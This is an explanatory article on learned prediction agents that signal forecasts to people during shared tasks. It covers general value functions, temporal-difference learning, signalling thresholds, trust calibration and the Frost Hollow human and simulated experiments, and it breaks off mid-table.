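# How people understand and trust learned agents that share their predictions during joint tasks

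## What it means for a learned agent to share a prediction

Some machines that share a task with a person learn to predict what is about to happen and signal the prediction during the task, through a vibration, a sound, a marker on a screen or a word. Researchers in machine learning and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) study whether users understand such a machine, how much they trust it, and whether the person and machine do better together than the person would alone.

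A prediction agent is a machine partner that predicts something and signals its prediction to a person. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple example, a virtual-reality game tested with one participant, who was a member of the research team. The player stands in a sunbeam in a winter clearing and slowly collects heat, which buys points. Roughly every twenty seconds, a cold wind blows and takes the heat of anyone still in the open. Walking out takes about a second, so a player who waits to feel the wind leaves too late. The player holds two controllers. The left one vibrates while the wind blows, and the right one vibrates when the agent predicts that the next gust is close. The agent started every five-minute trial from zero and had to learn the timing of the wind again.

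### How the agent learns to predict

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to predict and increase its future reward, a number it receives at each step. The central quantity is value, the total reward the agent can expect from its current situation (its state) onward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, the reward at the next step counts in full, the following reward is multiplied by 0.9, and the one after that by 0.81. With a γ of 0, the prediction covers only the next step, and with a γ near 1 it extends far ahead.

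The agent in the clearing needs no reward. It applies the arithmetic of value to a different quantity, and the result is a general value function, or GVF: a learned prediction of the discounted future sum of any chosen signal. The chosen signal is the cumulant. It can be almost anything measurable; the examples in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, are whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible in an image. For the wind, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, use a cumulant of 1 while the hazard is present and 0 otherwise. Written out term by term, the GVF that Brenneis and colleagues define is

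$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,C_1+\gamma C_2+\gamma^2 C_3+\dots\;\middle|\;s\,\right]$$

Here s is the current state, C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the cumulants one, two and three steps later, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might follow s. The number rises as the wind gets closer because the upcoming 1s are discounted less.

The same formula can express other questions. If the cumulant is 1 at every step, and the discount stays at 1 until the wind arrives and then drops to 0, the sum equals the number of steps left, so the GVF is a countdown. As *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) sets out, a full specification also includes a policy, meaning a way of behaving. The policy matters because what happens next often depends on what somebody does. The wind blows whatever the player does, but a robot arm hits a wall only if somebody steers it there.

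An agent cannot wait for an infinite sum to finish before it learns anything. Temporal-difference learning gets round this by correcting each estimate with the help of the next one. Write V(s) for the current estimate in state s, and s′ for the state that follows. After each step the agent computes an error δ and moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

$$\delta = C + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

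The learning rate α sets what fraction of the error is corrected at each update. Suppose that the agent distinguishes the moments three steps, two steps and one step before a gust. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the sum stops when the gust arrives. After the first two gusts, the estimates are 0, 0.225 and 0.75, in that order. The steps before the third gust then go as follows.

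1. The agent passes from three steps before the gust to two. There is no wind, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0 = 0.2025, and the earliest estimate rises from 0 to 0.101.
2. It passes from two steps to one. Now δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, and the middle estimate rises from 0.225 to 0.45.
3. The wind arrives. The cumulant is 1 and nothing follows, so δ = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the last estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

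| Estimates after | Three steps before | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gust 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Gust 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Gust 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Gust 5 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| Many gusts | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With each gust, the prediction spreads one moment further back in time. If the controller vibrates whenever the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.4, the vibration comes one step ahead of the wind after the first gust, two steps ahead after the third, and three steps ahead only after the fifth. Turning a learned prediction into a signal by a fixed rule like this is called Pavlovian signalling. The interval between the signal and the predicted event is the lead time. A player who needs two steps to reach shelter gets no useful warning from the agent until the third gust has passed. Brenneis and colleagues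 used a faster relative of this learning method, TD(λ), which also applies part of each correction directly to the moments just before.

### What an agent may share, and why a person would want it

A learned agent can predict events in the world outside both partners, such as a gust of wind or the bump of a robotic limb against a table. *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication* (2014) describes a limb whose software learned to predict the electrical load that comes with an impact and passed that prediction to the user as vibration. One advantage of predicting events is that the person can usually check whether they happen.

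An agent may instead use an intention display to share its own next action or its goal. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks make and serve onion soup, and if they head for the same square, they block each other and neither moves. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds on-screen arrows and icons to show where the machine's cook is likely to go next, so the human player can plan around it. A robot can sometimes do without a display if it orders its actions well. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) defines a plan as *t*-predictable if a person who knows the overall goal can infer the remaining actions after watching only the first *t*.

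Agents also form guesses about their partners. When a person and a robot steer an arm together, the robot often has to infer which object the person is after. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) has the robot show its inference through augmented reality and touch, because otherwise people cannot tell what it has inferred. People know their own goals, so they can spot a wrong guess about them at once, but they are less able to check a guess about their own reliability. Such a guess may still be useful. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work that ties appropriate trust to the human's likelihood of being right as well as the machine's.

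A GVF does not provide a measure of confidence, which is separate from all of these. With γ at 0.9, an estimate of about 0.5 can mean an even chance of a gust at the next step, a certain gust seven steps away (0.9⁶ is 0.53), or, as in the first row of the table, a certain gust at the next step that the agent has met only once. A player who feels the same vibration in each case cannot tell them apart. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) includes a robot's goals, behaviour and level of uncertainty among the things that people need to be able to infer about it.

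Brenneis and colleagues give two reasons a person might want an agent to share its predictions: the person cannot make the prediction, or would rather not. People often cannot make a prediction because they lack the sensory information. In *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (Parker, Dawson and Pilarski, 2023), the single participant steered a robot arm while facing away from it and hearing white noise through headphones, so a warning sound was the only source of information about the walls. The set-up is artificial, but people who use a prosthetic hand have a milder version of the same problem, because the device is full of sensors but gives them little feeling. People may also gladly leave a prediction to the agent because making it takes effort. Anyone can count off twenty seconds, but counting for five minutes while doing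 something else is tiring.

*Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments by Edwards and colleagues in which people with and without amputations controlled a robot arm one joint at a time. The arm's software learned to predict which joint they would want next. When its predictions were close to 100% accurate, users switched joints by hand less often and appeared to feel less need to watch the arm. Users also reported more trust as they became familiar with the task and the learning software.

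### Understanding, trust, reliance and calibration

Understanding the arm, trusting it, relying on it and doing better because of it are different things, and those users could have done some of them without the others.

Understanding is how well a person can say what a signal means and foresee what the agent will do. Receiving a signal does not by itself give a person this understanding. Pilarski and colleagues point out in the Frost Hollow paper that the machine's cumulant, discount and threshold fix the meaning of a vibration, but the person who feels it has at first no reason to connect it with anything. A player may also learn that the vibration means wind without learning that the agent will miss the first few gusts.

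Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the agent, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The standard definition in human factors, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is slightly different. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. On their account, attitudes lead to intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, with obstacles at each stage. The behaviour is reliance, such as following the signal or leaving work to the agent. People may trust a machine but not rely on it because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people may also have to use a system they trust little.

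More trust or reliance is not always better. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty automated navigation system, which took the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and how paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Because calibration depends on both trust and reliability, a single overall trust score cannot establish it, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues. For behaviour, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Joint performance is what the person and agent achieve together, which is measured in points in the clearing.

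Suppose a player's agent gives good warning of eight gusts in ten and misses the two that break the rhythm. The early gusts happen to be regular, so the player comes to trust the agent more than its accuracy justifies, and calibration falls. Then someone explains that the agent only measures the time since the last gust. The player can now foresee the misses, so understanding rises and trust drops, which improves calibration. Next, the player has to add up numbers read out over the headphones and can no longer count seconds as a check. Reliance rises, although trust has not, and the score falls because the player no longer anticipates the two gusts in ten that the agent misses. Later the sums stop, and the player notices that the vibration usually comes with time to spare. The player starts staying in the sun a little longer after each vibration, following the signal less closely and scoring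 more.

In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), people thought better of the collaboration when an agent shared its beliefs about a teammate's goal, but performance did not improve. Common methods can hide the difference between trust and reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy a tool is and recording how far people rely on it. This method cannot distinguish a player who follows the vibration out of trust from one who follows it because they are busy with sums.

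### Agents that are still learning

Most machine-learning systems learn before release and then stay fixed, so a user who has found out how reliable one is can keep using that knowledge. When an agent learns during use, that knowledge goes out of date. In the worked example, the warning goes from useless to ample within five gusts, which at twenty-second intervals is under two minutes. A player whose trust stayed moderate throughout would trust the agent too much at first (overtrust) and too little by the end (distrust). Lee and See list temporal specificity, roughly how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, among the marks of appropriate trust, and trust in a learning agent needs a high degree of it.

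People's trust may lag behind a learning agent's improvement. Brenneis and colleagues suspect, from their one participant, that trust depends mainly on early encounters, which is when the agent performs worst. The cause of a failure may also matter. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) reports a study by Luo of automated vehicles, in which performance changes from inside the system, such as sensor failures, affected trust more than changes from outside, such as roadworks. An untrained agent's errors are also internal, but whether people judge them as they judge sensor failures is an open question.

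An agent can also become less dependable for the user because heeding its warnings prevents the event it predicts. Suppose the estimate of 0.875 from the table now predicts contact between a robot arm and a wall. The user hears the warning and stops the arm before it touches the wall. The cumulant is therefore 0, and with nothing else to predict, the update halves the estimate to 0.44. A second success halves it again to 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so on the third approach there is no warning and the arm hits the wall. Parker and colleagues describe this forgetting in their robot arm, and in an earlier study the same group had to freeze learning during trials to avoid it.

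The person is learning at the same time as the agent. Brenneis and colleagues expect newcomers to go through a phase in which both partners are working out the task, and they decline to predict how this will affect trust. The prosthetics experiments suggest that the person's understanding can also help the agent. Users who knew more about how the arm learned tended to act in ways that were easier to learn from, and the arm's predictions improved sooner.

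## How a prediction is turned into a signal

A learned prediction is a number that changes many times a second, and a person in the middle of a task can do little with the raw number. The designer has to decide what the agent predicts, how far ahead it predicts, how it keeps track of time, how high the number must be before the agent signals, and whether the person feels, hears or sees the signal. A poor choice in any of these can make an accurate prediction reach the person too late to use.

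### From reflex to signal

The simplest way to connect a prediction to behaviour comes from Ivan Pavlov's experiments on conditioning. A dog salivates when food reaches its mouth, but the saliva takes a moment to flow. Once the dog has learned that a bell comes before food, it salivates at the bell and can swallow sooner. Learning changes only the timing of the response. The dog does not have to decide to respond early or be rewarded for it.

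Pavlovian control gives a machine the same kind of reflex. The machine takes one fixed action while its learned prediction of an event is above a threshold or the event is happening, and a different action otherwise. In Pavlovian signalling, the fixed response is a signal to another decision-maker. Pilarski and colleagues define it as a process that uses a fixed mapping from learned predictions to signals, so the definition of the prediction and the mapping together determine what the signal means for the sender.

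In the automated trials of the robot-arm study by Parker and colleagues, the arm backed away from the wall and reversed whenever its prediction of contact passed a threshold, which amounts to Pavlovian control. When a person controlled the arm, passing the same threshold produced a sound, and the person decided how to respond.

### What to predict, and how far ahead

The agent in the winter clearing predicts wind, and the robot arm predicts contact with a wall. Once a designer has chosen the event, the agent can predict it in two ways. An accumulation prediction estimates how much of the event is coming, giving less weight to later moments. A countdown, introduced earlier, estimates how many steps remain until the event. As the event approaches, an accumulation prediction rises and a countdown falls, so they need opposite signalling rules.

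| | Accumulation | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant | 1 during the event, otherwise 0 | 1 at every step |
| Discount | Constant, such as 0.9 | 1 until the event, then 0 |
| As the event gets closer | The prediction rises | The prediction falls |
| The signal is on when the prediction is | Above the threshold | At or below the threshold |
| Before any learning, with estimates at 0 | The signal is off | The signal is on |

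As the last row shows, an untrained accumulation agent is silent and misses the first events, while an untrained countdown agent signals all the time. In Pilarski and colleagues' simulations, the countdown agent took roughly 100 steps to start switching the signal off.

Accumulation predictions also depend on how long the event lasts. If the designer set the cumulant to 1 only when the wind starts, a perfect prediction of the next gust could never exceed 1, and a threshold of 10 would never trigger a signal. A threshold can therefore be interpreted only in relation to its prediction, so the virtual-reality game's threshold of 10 and the robot arm's threshold of 400 can't be compared directly as measures of caution.

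The question a prediction answers may also include a way of behaving. One version of the robot arm learned two predictions, one for each direction of movement, so that it could keep its prediction about the left wall while moving right. Parker and colleagues hoped these "what if" questions would stop the arm from forgetting walls that its user had learned to avoid, but the arm still forgot them.

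The designer also chooses the horizon of an accumulation prediction through its discount, which is 0.99 in the game in the clearing. The game advances in steps of about 8 milliseconds, and each gust lasts 4 seconds, or 500 steps. The calculations that follow are idealised arithmetic based on these settings, and are not results from the study. They assume one update per step and a perfect prediction. If the next gust is *n* steps away, the prediction is

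$$0.99^{n}+0.99^{n+1}+\dots+0.99^{n+499}=0.99^{n}\times\frac{1-0.99^{500}}{1-0.99}\approx 99.3\times 0.99^{n}$$

The prediction is about 99 just before the gust starts and about 36 when the gust is 100 steps (0.8 seconds) away. Each additional step before the gust lowers the prediction by another 1%.

A much lower discount would make the agent short-sighted. With a discount of 0.95, the prediction would peak at 20 but would be only 0.07 when the gust was 0.89 seconds away. A small amount of noise in the estimate would hide a value that low. The participant needed those 0.89 seconds to walk out of the wind's reach, so any later signal was useless.

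A higher discount makes the signal's timing more sensitive to errors in the prediction. With a discount of 0.999, the prediction would change by only 0.1% per step, so an estimate that was 10% too high would trigger the signal about 95 steps, or three-quarters of a second, too early. With 0.99, the same error would move the signal by less than a tenth of a second. The discount works best when the prediction fades over a time close to the lead time the person needs.

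How far ahead in time a discount reaches also depends on the length of each step. In the simulated version of the clearing, the agent used a lower discount, 0.9, but looked several times further ahead because each step stood for about half a second.

### How the agent keeps time

The agent in the clearing senses only whether the wind is blowing. Its input doesn't change between gusts, so it needs an internal clock before it can predict anything. The designer builds this clock as a row of time bins, with exactly one active at any moment, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each bin.

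In the bit cascade, every bin lasts the same amount of time, half a second in the virtual-reality game. The active position moves along the row one bin at a time and returns to the beginning when a gust ends. In the tile-coded trace, later bins last longer. The bins are equal slices of the range of a quantity that starts at 1 after each gust and decays exponentially. Because the decay slows down, the quantity takes longer to cross each successive slice.

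The game used up to 40 bins and a decay of 0.998 per step. If the decay applies at every 8-millisecond step, the active bin *t* steps after a gust is the whole-number part of

$$40\times\left(1-0.998^{t}\right)$$

counting from zero. On this formula, the first bin lasts a tenth of a second. The second-to-last bin runs from 12.0 to 14.7 seconds after the gust, and the last one covers everything from then until the clock restarts. With gusts at regular 20-second intervals, the next wind starts 16 seconds after the last one stopped. A single bin therefore covers the final 1.3 seconds of calm and the whole of the next gust.

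The agent learns faster with wide bins because it has fewer estimates to learn and corrects each one more often. The last bin of the trace is active for about five seconds in every cycle, and the agent corrects that bin's single estimate at every step, more than 600 times per gust. The bit cascade divides the same period into ten or eleven bins, each with its own estimate and each active for only about 60 steps. As in the earlier example with five gusts, the prediction has to spread backwards from bin to bin before it can give a warning. In the virtual-reality game, the tile-coded trace gave useful signals several gusts sooner than the bit cascade.

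Wide bins also help when a gust comes late. Suppose the first two gusts come after 13 seconds of calm and the third after 20. Each gust lasts 4 seconds, so the clock has only reached 17 seconds during the first two. The bit cascade spends the last 3 seconds before the third gust in bins it has never used, where the estimates are still zero, so the prediction drops just before the gust arrives. The last bin of the trace has no upper limit, so the agent keeps using the estimate it has already learned.

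The trace is less precise than the bit cascade because it makes the agent treat different moments as if they were the same, which researchers call temporal aliasing. In the last bin of the trace, a perfect prediction would climb from about 20 to about 99 before the wind starts, but the agent has only one estimate for the whole climb. It keeps correcting that estimate while the bin is active, so the prediction drifts, but the drift reflects what has just happened and does not forecast the wind. The bit cascade has narrower bins, so the agent can follow the climb in half-second stages once it has had enough gusts to learn them.

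The timing of the restart matters too. An oscillator cycles at a fixed period regardless of the wind. It predicts as well as the bit cascade if its period exactly matches that of the gusts, but is useless if the timing of the gusts varies. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the Frost Hollow work, describes a bit cascade that returns to its first bin as soon as the wind starts and stays there until the wind stops, so the agent cannot tell one moment of a gust from another.

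A robot arm can use its position instead of a clock. Parker and colleagues divided the arm's range of movement into 32 equal bins and did the same for its speed, so the agent can look up the prediction for a place the arm has not yet reached. In what they call look-ahead learning, the agent updates the estimate for the arm's current bin but signals according to the estimate for a bin further along. The person is then warned while the arm is still some distance from the wall, and the estimate behind the warning does not shrink each time the person stops early, which largely solved the problem of forgetting.

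### When to signal

In the clearing, the idealised prediction n steps before the wind is 99.3 × 0.99ⁿ. With a threshold of 10, it triggers the signal about 228 steps, or 1.8 seconds, before the wind. The player needs 0.89 seconds to walk to safety, which leaves almost a second to notice the vibration and react. Each doubling of the threshold shortens the warning by 69 steps, or 0.55 seconds. A threshold above about 32 leaves less than 0.89 seconds, so even a perfect agent would warn the player too late.

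If the gusts are perfectly regular, there is no reason to set the threshold near 32, because the player loses only a little time in the sun with a low threshold. The choice is harder when the timing varies. In the game's random condition, the calm between gusts lasts from 12 to 22 seconds, with all lengths equally likely. Suppose the agent's prediction accounts for this range and for how long the calm has lasted, and is the correct average over all the gusts that could still come. Twelve seconds in, a gust could start at any moment, but most of the possible gusts are still far away. The average is therefore only 7.9, and a threshold of 10 does not trigger a signal until 14.1 seconds.

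The table shows the idealised results for four thresholds. A gust counts as missed if the warning is shorter than 0.89 seconds or never comes, and a signal is a false alarm if the wind has still not arrived 5 seconds after it starts.

| Threshold | Lead time, regular gusts | Missed, irregular gusts | False alarms, irregular gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.9 s | 0% | 59% |
| 5 | 2.4 s | 5% | 54% |
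| 10 | 1.8 s | 30% | 29% |
| 20 | 1.3 s | 70% | 0% |

The threshold determines which kind of error the player faces, but no threshold removes both, because the agent cannot predict when an irregular gust will come.

How much each error matters depends on the task. In the clearing, it takes at least 26.7 seconds in the sun to fill the heat gauge, and 0.2 seconds of wind empties it. If the threshold is lowered from 10 to 2.5, a player who always leaves at the signal loses about 3 seconds of sun per gust but avoids being caught in the open by 30% of gusts. On these figures, the lower threshold is better only when the gauge is more than about a third full. The agent never observes the gauge, so with a fixed threshold its signal does not depend on how full the gauge is. A player who keeps track of the heat can adjust for this by treating the same vibration as urgent when the gauge is full and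 optional when it is empty.

If the designer chooses the threshold for regular gusts and the gusts then become irregular, a countdown agent misses more of them than an accumulation agent. A countdown threshold of 228 steps gives the same 1.8 seconds of warning when the timing is regular, but misses 72% of gusts when it is irregular, compared with 30% for the accumulation prediction. The countdown is a plain average of the remaining time, so a possible gust ten seconds away raises it a lot. The accumulation prediction is discounted, so the same gust has almost no effect on it. Raising the countdown threshold to about 4 seconds would bring the misses back down to 30%, but the designer would have to know in advance that the timing varies. Pilarski and colleagues also concluded that countdowns are more likely to cause trouble when intervals are long or variable.

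A real agent's estimates follow recent gusts instead of the correct average, so a few short intervals in a row make the signal come earlier in the next cycle. According to Butcher and colleagues, the best threshold depends on the prediction's timescale, the lead time that the response needs, and the prediction's accuracy. Accuracy changes as the agent learns, so a threshold that suits a trained agent may not suit one that has just started learning. For the virtual-reality game, Pilarski and colleagues chose the threshold and the bin widths so that both clocks would give about equal notice late in a trial. They thought afterwards that a lower threshold or wider bins would probably have made the bit cascade useful sooner, and they recommend considering both early and late learning when setting these values.

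### Which sense receives the signal

In the clearing, the warning is a full-strength vibration in the right hand. A warning sound would have to compete with the background wind noise, which repeats every seven seconds, and the random bird calls that the designers added to make counting harder. The left hand is reserved for the wind itself, so the player can feel whether each prediction comes true.

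Parker and colleagues used sound for the warning and reserved the controller's vibration for the end of a trial. The same sound marked both real and predicted contact, so a user who hears it knows to stop but cannot tell from the sound alone whether the arm has already touched the wall. This makes it harder to learn how accurate the agent is.

The equipment can also use up part of the lead time. The warning sound started with a delay, and the participant then needed time to react. A look-ahead of two bins was enough when the arm moved automatically but too short for the participant, so the researchers lengthened it to four. Neither study compared one sense with another, so they do not show whether vibration or sound works better.

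A signal can also have more levels than on and off. Edwards and colleagues used a vibration that grew stronger with the prediction, which could show the user both that an event was coming and how close it was. Pilarski and colleagues preferred a single on-off signal, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which include saying no more than the purpose requires. In a preliminary simulation, they found that a machine receiving a richer signal might learn more slowly but did better in the end.

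### Fixed rules and learned codes

Most artificial limbs that give their users feedback use a fixed link from a sensor to a vibration or sound, with no learning. At the other extreme, two partners can develop a code from scratch, learning both which signals to send and what they mean. Pavlovian signalling lies in between, because the agent learns the prediction and the designer fixes the rule that converts it into a signal.

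The main argument for a fixed rule is that it is easier for the person to learn. The person can discover what the vibration is useful for by noticing what follows it, without knowing the cumulant, discount or threshold behind it. If the agent were also changing its code, the vibration's meaning would change while the person was learning it. The agent also has less to learn, since it needs only a prediction and no model of the person. In the simulations, the predictions settled in under 500 steps when the timing was regular. Codes that machines develop themselves could be more flexible and take less design work, but Pilarski and colleagues describe learning them as an open problem.

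A fixed rule does not change when it works badly. Someone who needs two seconds to reach shelter would need a threshold of about 8 or lower, so an agent with a threshold of 10 would always warn this person too late, however well it predicted. An agent that learned its own code could learn to signal earlier if its partner kept getting caught. Pilarski and colleagues suggest keeping the on-off signal but adjusting the threshold during use, though they did not test this. Such an agent might suit a slow walker better, but the walker would have to keep relearning how much time remains after the vibration.

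Even when the rule is fixed, the signal's meaning changes somewhat as the agent learns, because the lead time changes. A person who knows the rule still has to work out how much the agent has learned.

### Communicative capital

Pilarski and colleagues see Pavlovian signalling as a first step towards richer communication. This view is based on communicative capital, which they defined in a 2017 preprint on artificial limbs as the communication resources that a person and a device build up by working together. The proposal is theoretical, and the evidence they offer for it comes from earlier experiments that were not designed to test it.

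A modern artificial arm has many joints and sensors, but only a few independent signals pass between the arm and its user. Each signal can convey more if the user first learns what it stands for. Pilarski and colleagues compare this preparation to stopping a conversation to define a term, which causes a delay but afterwards lets a single word replace a sentence. Similarly, a vibration is only one bit, but a person who has learned what usually follows it can infer an event, its likely timing and some idea of what to do. The person may also miss part of the meaning or add something that the sender never put in.

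Predictions are a natural form of this capital because a device can acquire them during ordinary use, without separate training sessions. At least one partner has to be able to adapt, and according to the preprint, the most capital should form when both can. The preprint compares this to the partnership between a guide dog and its owner, who both need training. The owner has to learn which commands the dog knows and what it will do, and the dog must sometimes disobey because it has noticed a danger.

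*Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the argument, broadens the definition. Communicative capital now includes knowledge, conventions, beliefs and predictions about the partner, stored in the memory of both the person and the machine. By definition, it also eventually allows the two to do better together than either could alone. This makes the claim that capital improves performance impossible to disprove, because if a partnership fails to improve, one can always say that it did not build up enough capital. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure capital separately from performance. One possibility the paper mentions is using people's eye and body movements to estimate how well they can predict what their device will do.

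The journal version is also more cautious about the benefits. The preprint claims that a partnership's best possible performance strictly increases when the device pursues goals and the user treats it as doing so. In the journal version, Mathewson and colleagues drop the word "strictly" and note that two partners can hinder each other and achieve less than the sum of what they could do separately. They add that people often expect a machine to behave like a fixed mechanism, that keeping track of one that learns takes mental effort, and that users may give up on a device that seems to learn too slowly. They write that the hypothesis still needs testing and recommend controlled experiments that vary how much the person and the machine can each perceive, learn and decide.

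## Simulations with a machine in the person's place

Researchers can most easily control what each partner can perceive and learn when both partners are software. Pilarski and colleagues built a simplified version of the winter clearing in which a second learning machine takes the human player's role, and Butcher and colleagues report the same simulations more briefly. Both machines start with no experience, so the simulations can show how quickly a learned signal becomes useful and how it compares with a signal from a perfect predictor.

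### A row of seven places

The simulated clearing is a row of seven places. The sunbeam falls on the middle one, the two ends are sheltered, and the wind reaches the five in between. The control learner takes the player's role. At each step it moves one place left or right, or stays where it is. A step represents about half a second in virtual reality, but the simulation waits for the learner's choice, so reaction time has no effect.

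Each step in the sunbeam adds 0.5 units of heat. When the heat reaches the gauge's capacity, normally 6 units, the learner receives one point and the gauge returns to zero. The gauge also empties if the wind blows while the learner is away from the ends, but there is no other penalty. Shelter is three steps from the sunbeam, so the learner has to leave before the wind starts.

The control learner receives its position, its heat, whether the wind is blowing, and one bit (on or off) from its partner, the prediction agent. It has no clock and no memory of earlier steps. The prediction agent, like the agent in the virtual-reality game, senses only the wind and keeps time with an internal clock. A fixed threshold turns its accumulation prediction or countdown into the bit. The researchers chose thresholds that would give the learner the three steps it needs, but the learner must learn by trial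 and error what to do when the bit is on.

In the fixed condition, eight calm steps alternate with two windy ones. In the random condition, each calm has a new random length. The paper gives the range as 5 to 10 steps in its description of the experiments, but as 6 to 11 in another passage. In the drift condition, each calm lasts between 6 and 11 steps and differs from the previous one by at most one step, so the timing can shift far from where it started.

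Filling the gauge takes 12 steps, and a calm never lasts that long, so the learner must keep its heat through at least one gust to score. The researchers carried out 30 independent runs for each pairing of machines. Each run lasted 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or five million steps.

### Why the learner needs a partner

With a capacity of 6, the control learner could not score without a partner, because it had no memory and the task requires different moves in situations that look the same to it. Suppose the learner has 3 units of heat and stands one place to the left of the sunbeam in calm air. It may be walking to shelter or back, but its position, its heat and the wind are the same either way, so it has to choose in the same way on both walks. If it always steps towards the sunbeam, it never reaches shelter, and if it always steps away, it never returns. A correct warning bit is on during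 the walk out and off during the walk back, so the learner can use it to choose the right direction.

In the fixed condition, the highest possible score is 50 points per episode, or one point for every second gust. To reach it, the learner sometimes has to ignore a correct warning. It collects heat for six steps, carries 3 units to shelter, waits out the gust and returns for another six steps. The second warning comes when the gauge holds about 5 units. Two more steps in the sun complete the point and leave the gauge empty, so the wind can do no harm. A learner that shelters from every gust gets only four steps of sun per cycle and can score at most 33 points.

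### How fast the two machines learned

Pilarski and colleagues first ran the prediction agents alone. With regular gusts and a learning rate of 0.1, an accumulation agent signalled consistently after about 200 steps (20 gusts, or under two minutes at half a second per step). A countdown agent took about 500 steps (50 gusts, or about four minutes). These figures come from one run, which the researchers present as typical.

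When the timing was irregular, the predictions never settled. Even late in a run, the estimates sometimes moved so far that no signal came before the next gust. This happened mainly with countdowns. A lower learning rate reduced the swings in the estimates.

The control learner learned much more slowly than the prediction agent. According to Butcher and colleagues, it started to earn rewards after 200 to 600 episodes and needed roughly 600 to come close to its final score. That is 600,000 steps, at least 1,200 times as many as the prediction agent needed, and would take three and a half days of continuous interaction at half a second per step. One likely reason is that the prediction agent can correct its estimate at every step, while the control learner gets no reward until it has made a whole series of well-timed moves. People who have been told what a vibration means can skip most of this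 search, so the control learner's training time is a poor estimate of how long they would need.

### Comparison with a perfect predictor

A low score could mean that the predictions are bad, or that the learner cannot make good use of one bit. To tell these apart, the researchers also paired the control learner with an oracle, a program that does not learn but has access to the true number of steps before the next gust. The oracle switches the bit on when the wind is three steps away or closer. If the learner still scores badly with the oracle, inaccurate predictions cannot be the cause.

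Learners with an oracle often scored highest. In the best cases, learners whose partners had to learn the timing approached or equalled them. But when Pilarski and colleagues compared several control algorithms using one type of clock, the pairs with an oracle formed a separate, high-scoring group in all three conditions.

Most of the clocks led to similar scores, and the choice of clock mattered less than the prediction agent's learning rate and the timing of the gusts. Learners did somewhat better with a partner that used the bit cascade than with one that used a clock that blurs different moments together, but only when the gusts were regular. The oscillator, as expected, also helped only with regular gusts.

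The researchers also tested a bias unit, a "clock" with a single bin that never changes. An agent with this clock cannot tell one calm moment from another, so it cannot forecast the wind. Its estimate rises during a gust and declines afterwards, which means that an accumulation prediction falls as the next gust approaches, the opposite of what it should do. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bias unit was nevertheless competitive with the proper clocks in all three conditions. At 0.01, it nearly always failed:

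| Bias unit, learning rate 0.01 | Fixed | Random | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation, points per episode | 29.9 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Countdown | Virtually none | Virtually none | One point in one of 30 runs |

Pilarski and colleagues explain that, at a suitable learning rate, the estimate moves back and forth across the threshold, producing a usable signal. If the bit goes off at about the same point after every gust, the change marks the time as well as a correct warning would. The control learner starts with no fixed meaning for "on", so it can learn to leave when the bit goes off. The researchers conclude that a prediction's accuracy does not necessarily determine its usefulness as a signal.

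The learning rate also affected how much learners' scores differed between the two types of prediction their partner could use, accumulation and a countdown. The difference was clear at a rate of 0.1 and smaller at 0.01.

The choice of control algorithm made little difference. The main experiments used Expected Sarsa, which stores a value for every action in every situation and corrects it after each step. To estimate what will follow, it averages the values of the possible next actions, weighted by how likely the learner is to take them. Sarsa uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next, and Q-learning uses the highest value available. All three did well with an oracle, although Q-learning was unstable when the learner tried a random action only 1% of the time. Raising this to 10% removed the instability but lowered the final score. The three methods are similar and used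 the same table of situations, so the comparison does not show how well a receiver that remembers or plans ahead would do.

### When a correct warning lowered the score

In another experiment, Pilarski and colleagues reduced the capacity of the gauge from 6 units to 4. In the fixed condition, the control learner then did worse with the oracle than with no partner.

With a capacity of 4, the gauge fills in eight steps, exactly the length of a calm. A learner that never leaves the sunbeam therefore earns its point just before the wind arrives, and the gauge is empty when the gust hits. The table shows the most a learner could earn per episode with each of three habits. These figures are calculated from the rules and are not experimental results.

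| Habit, fixed condition | Capacity 6 | Capacity 4 |
|---|---|---|
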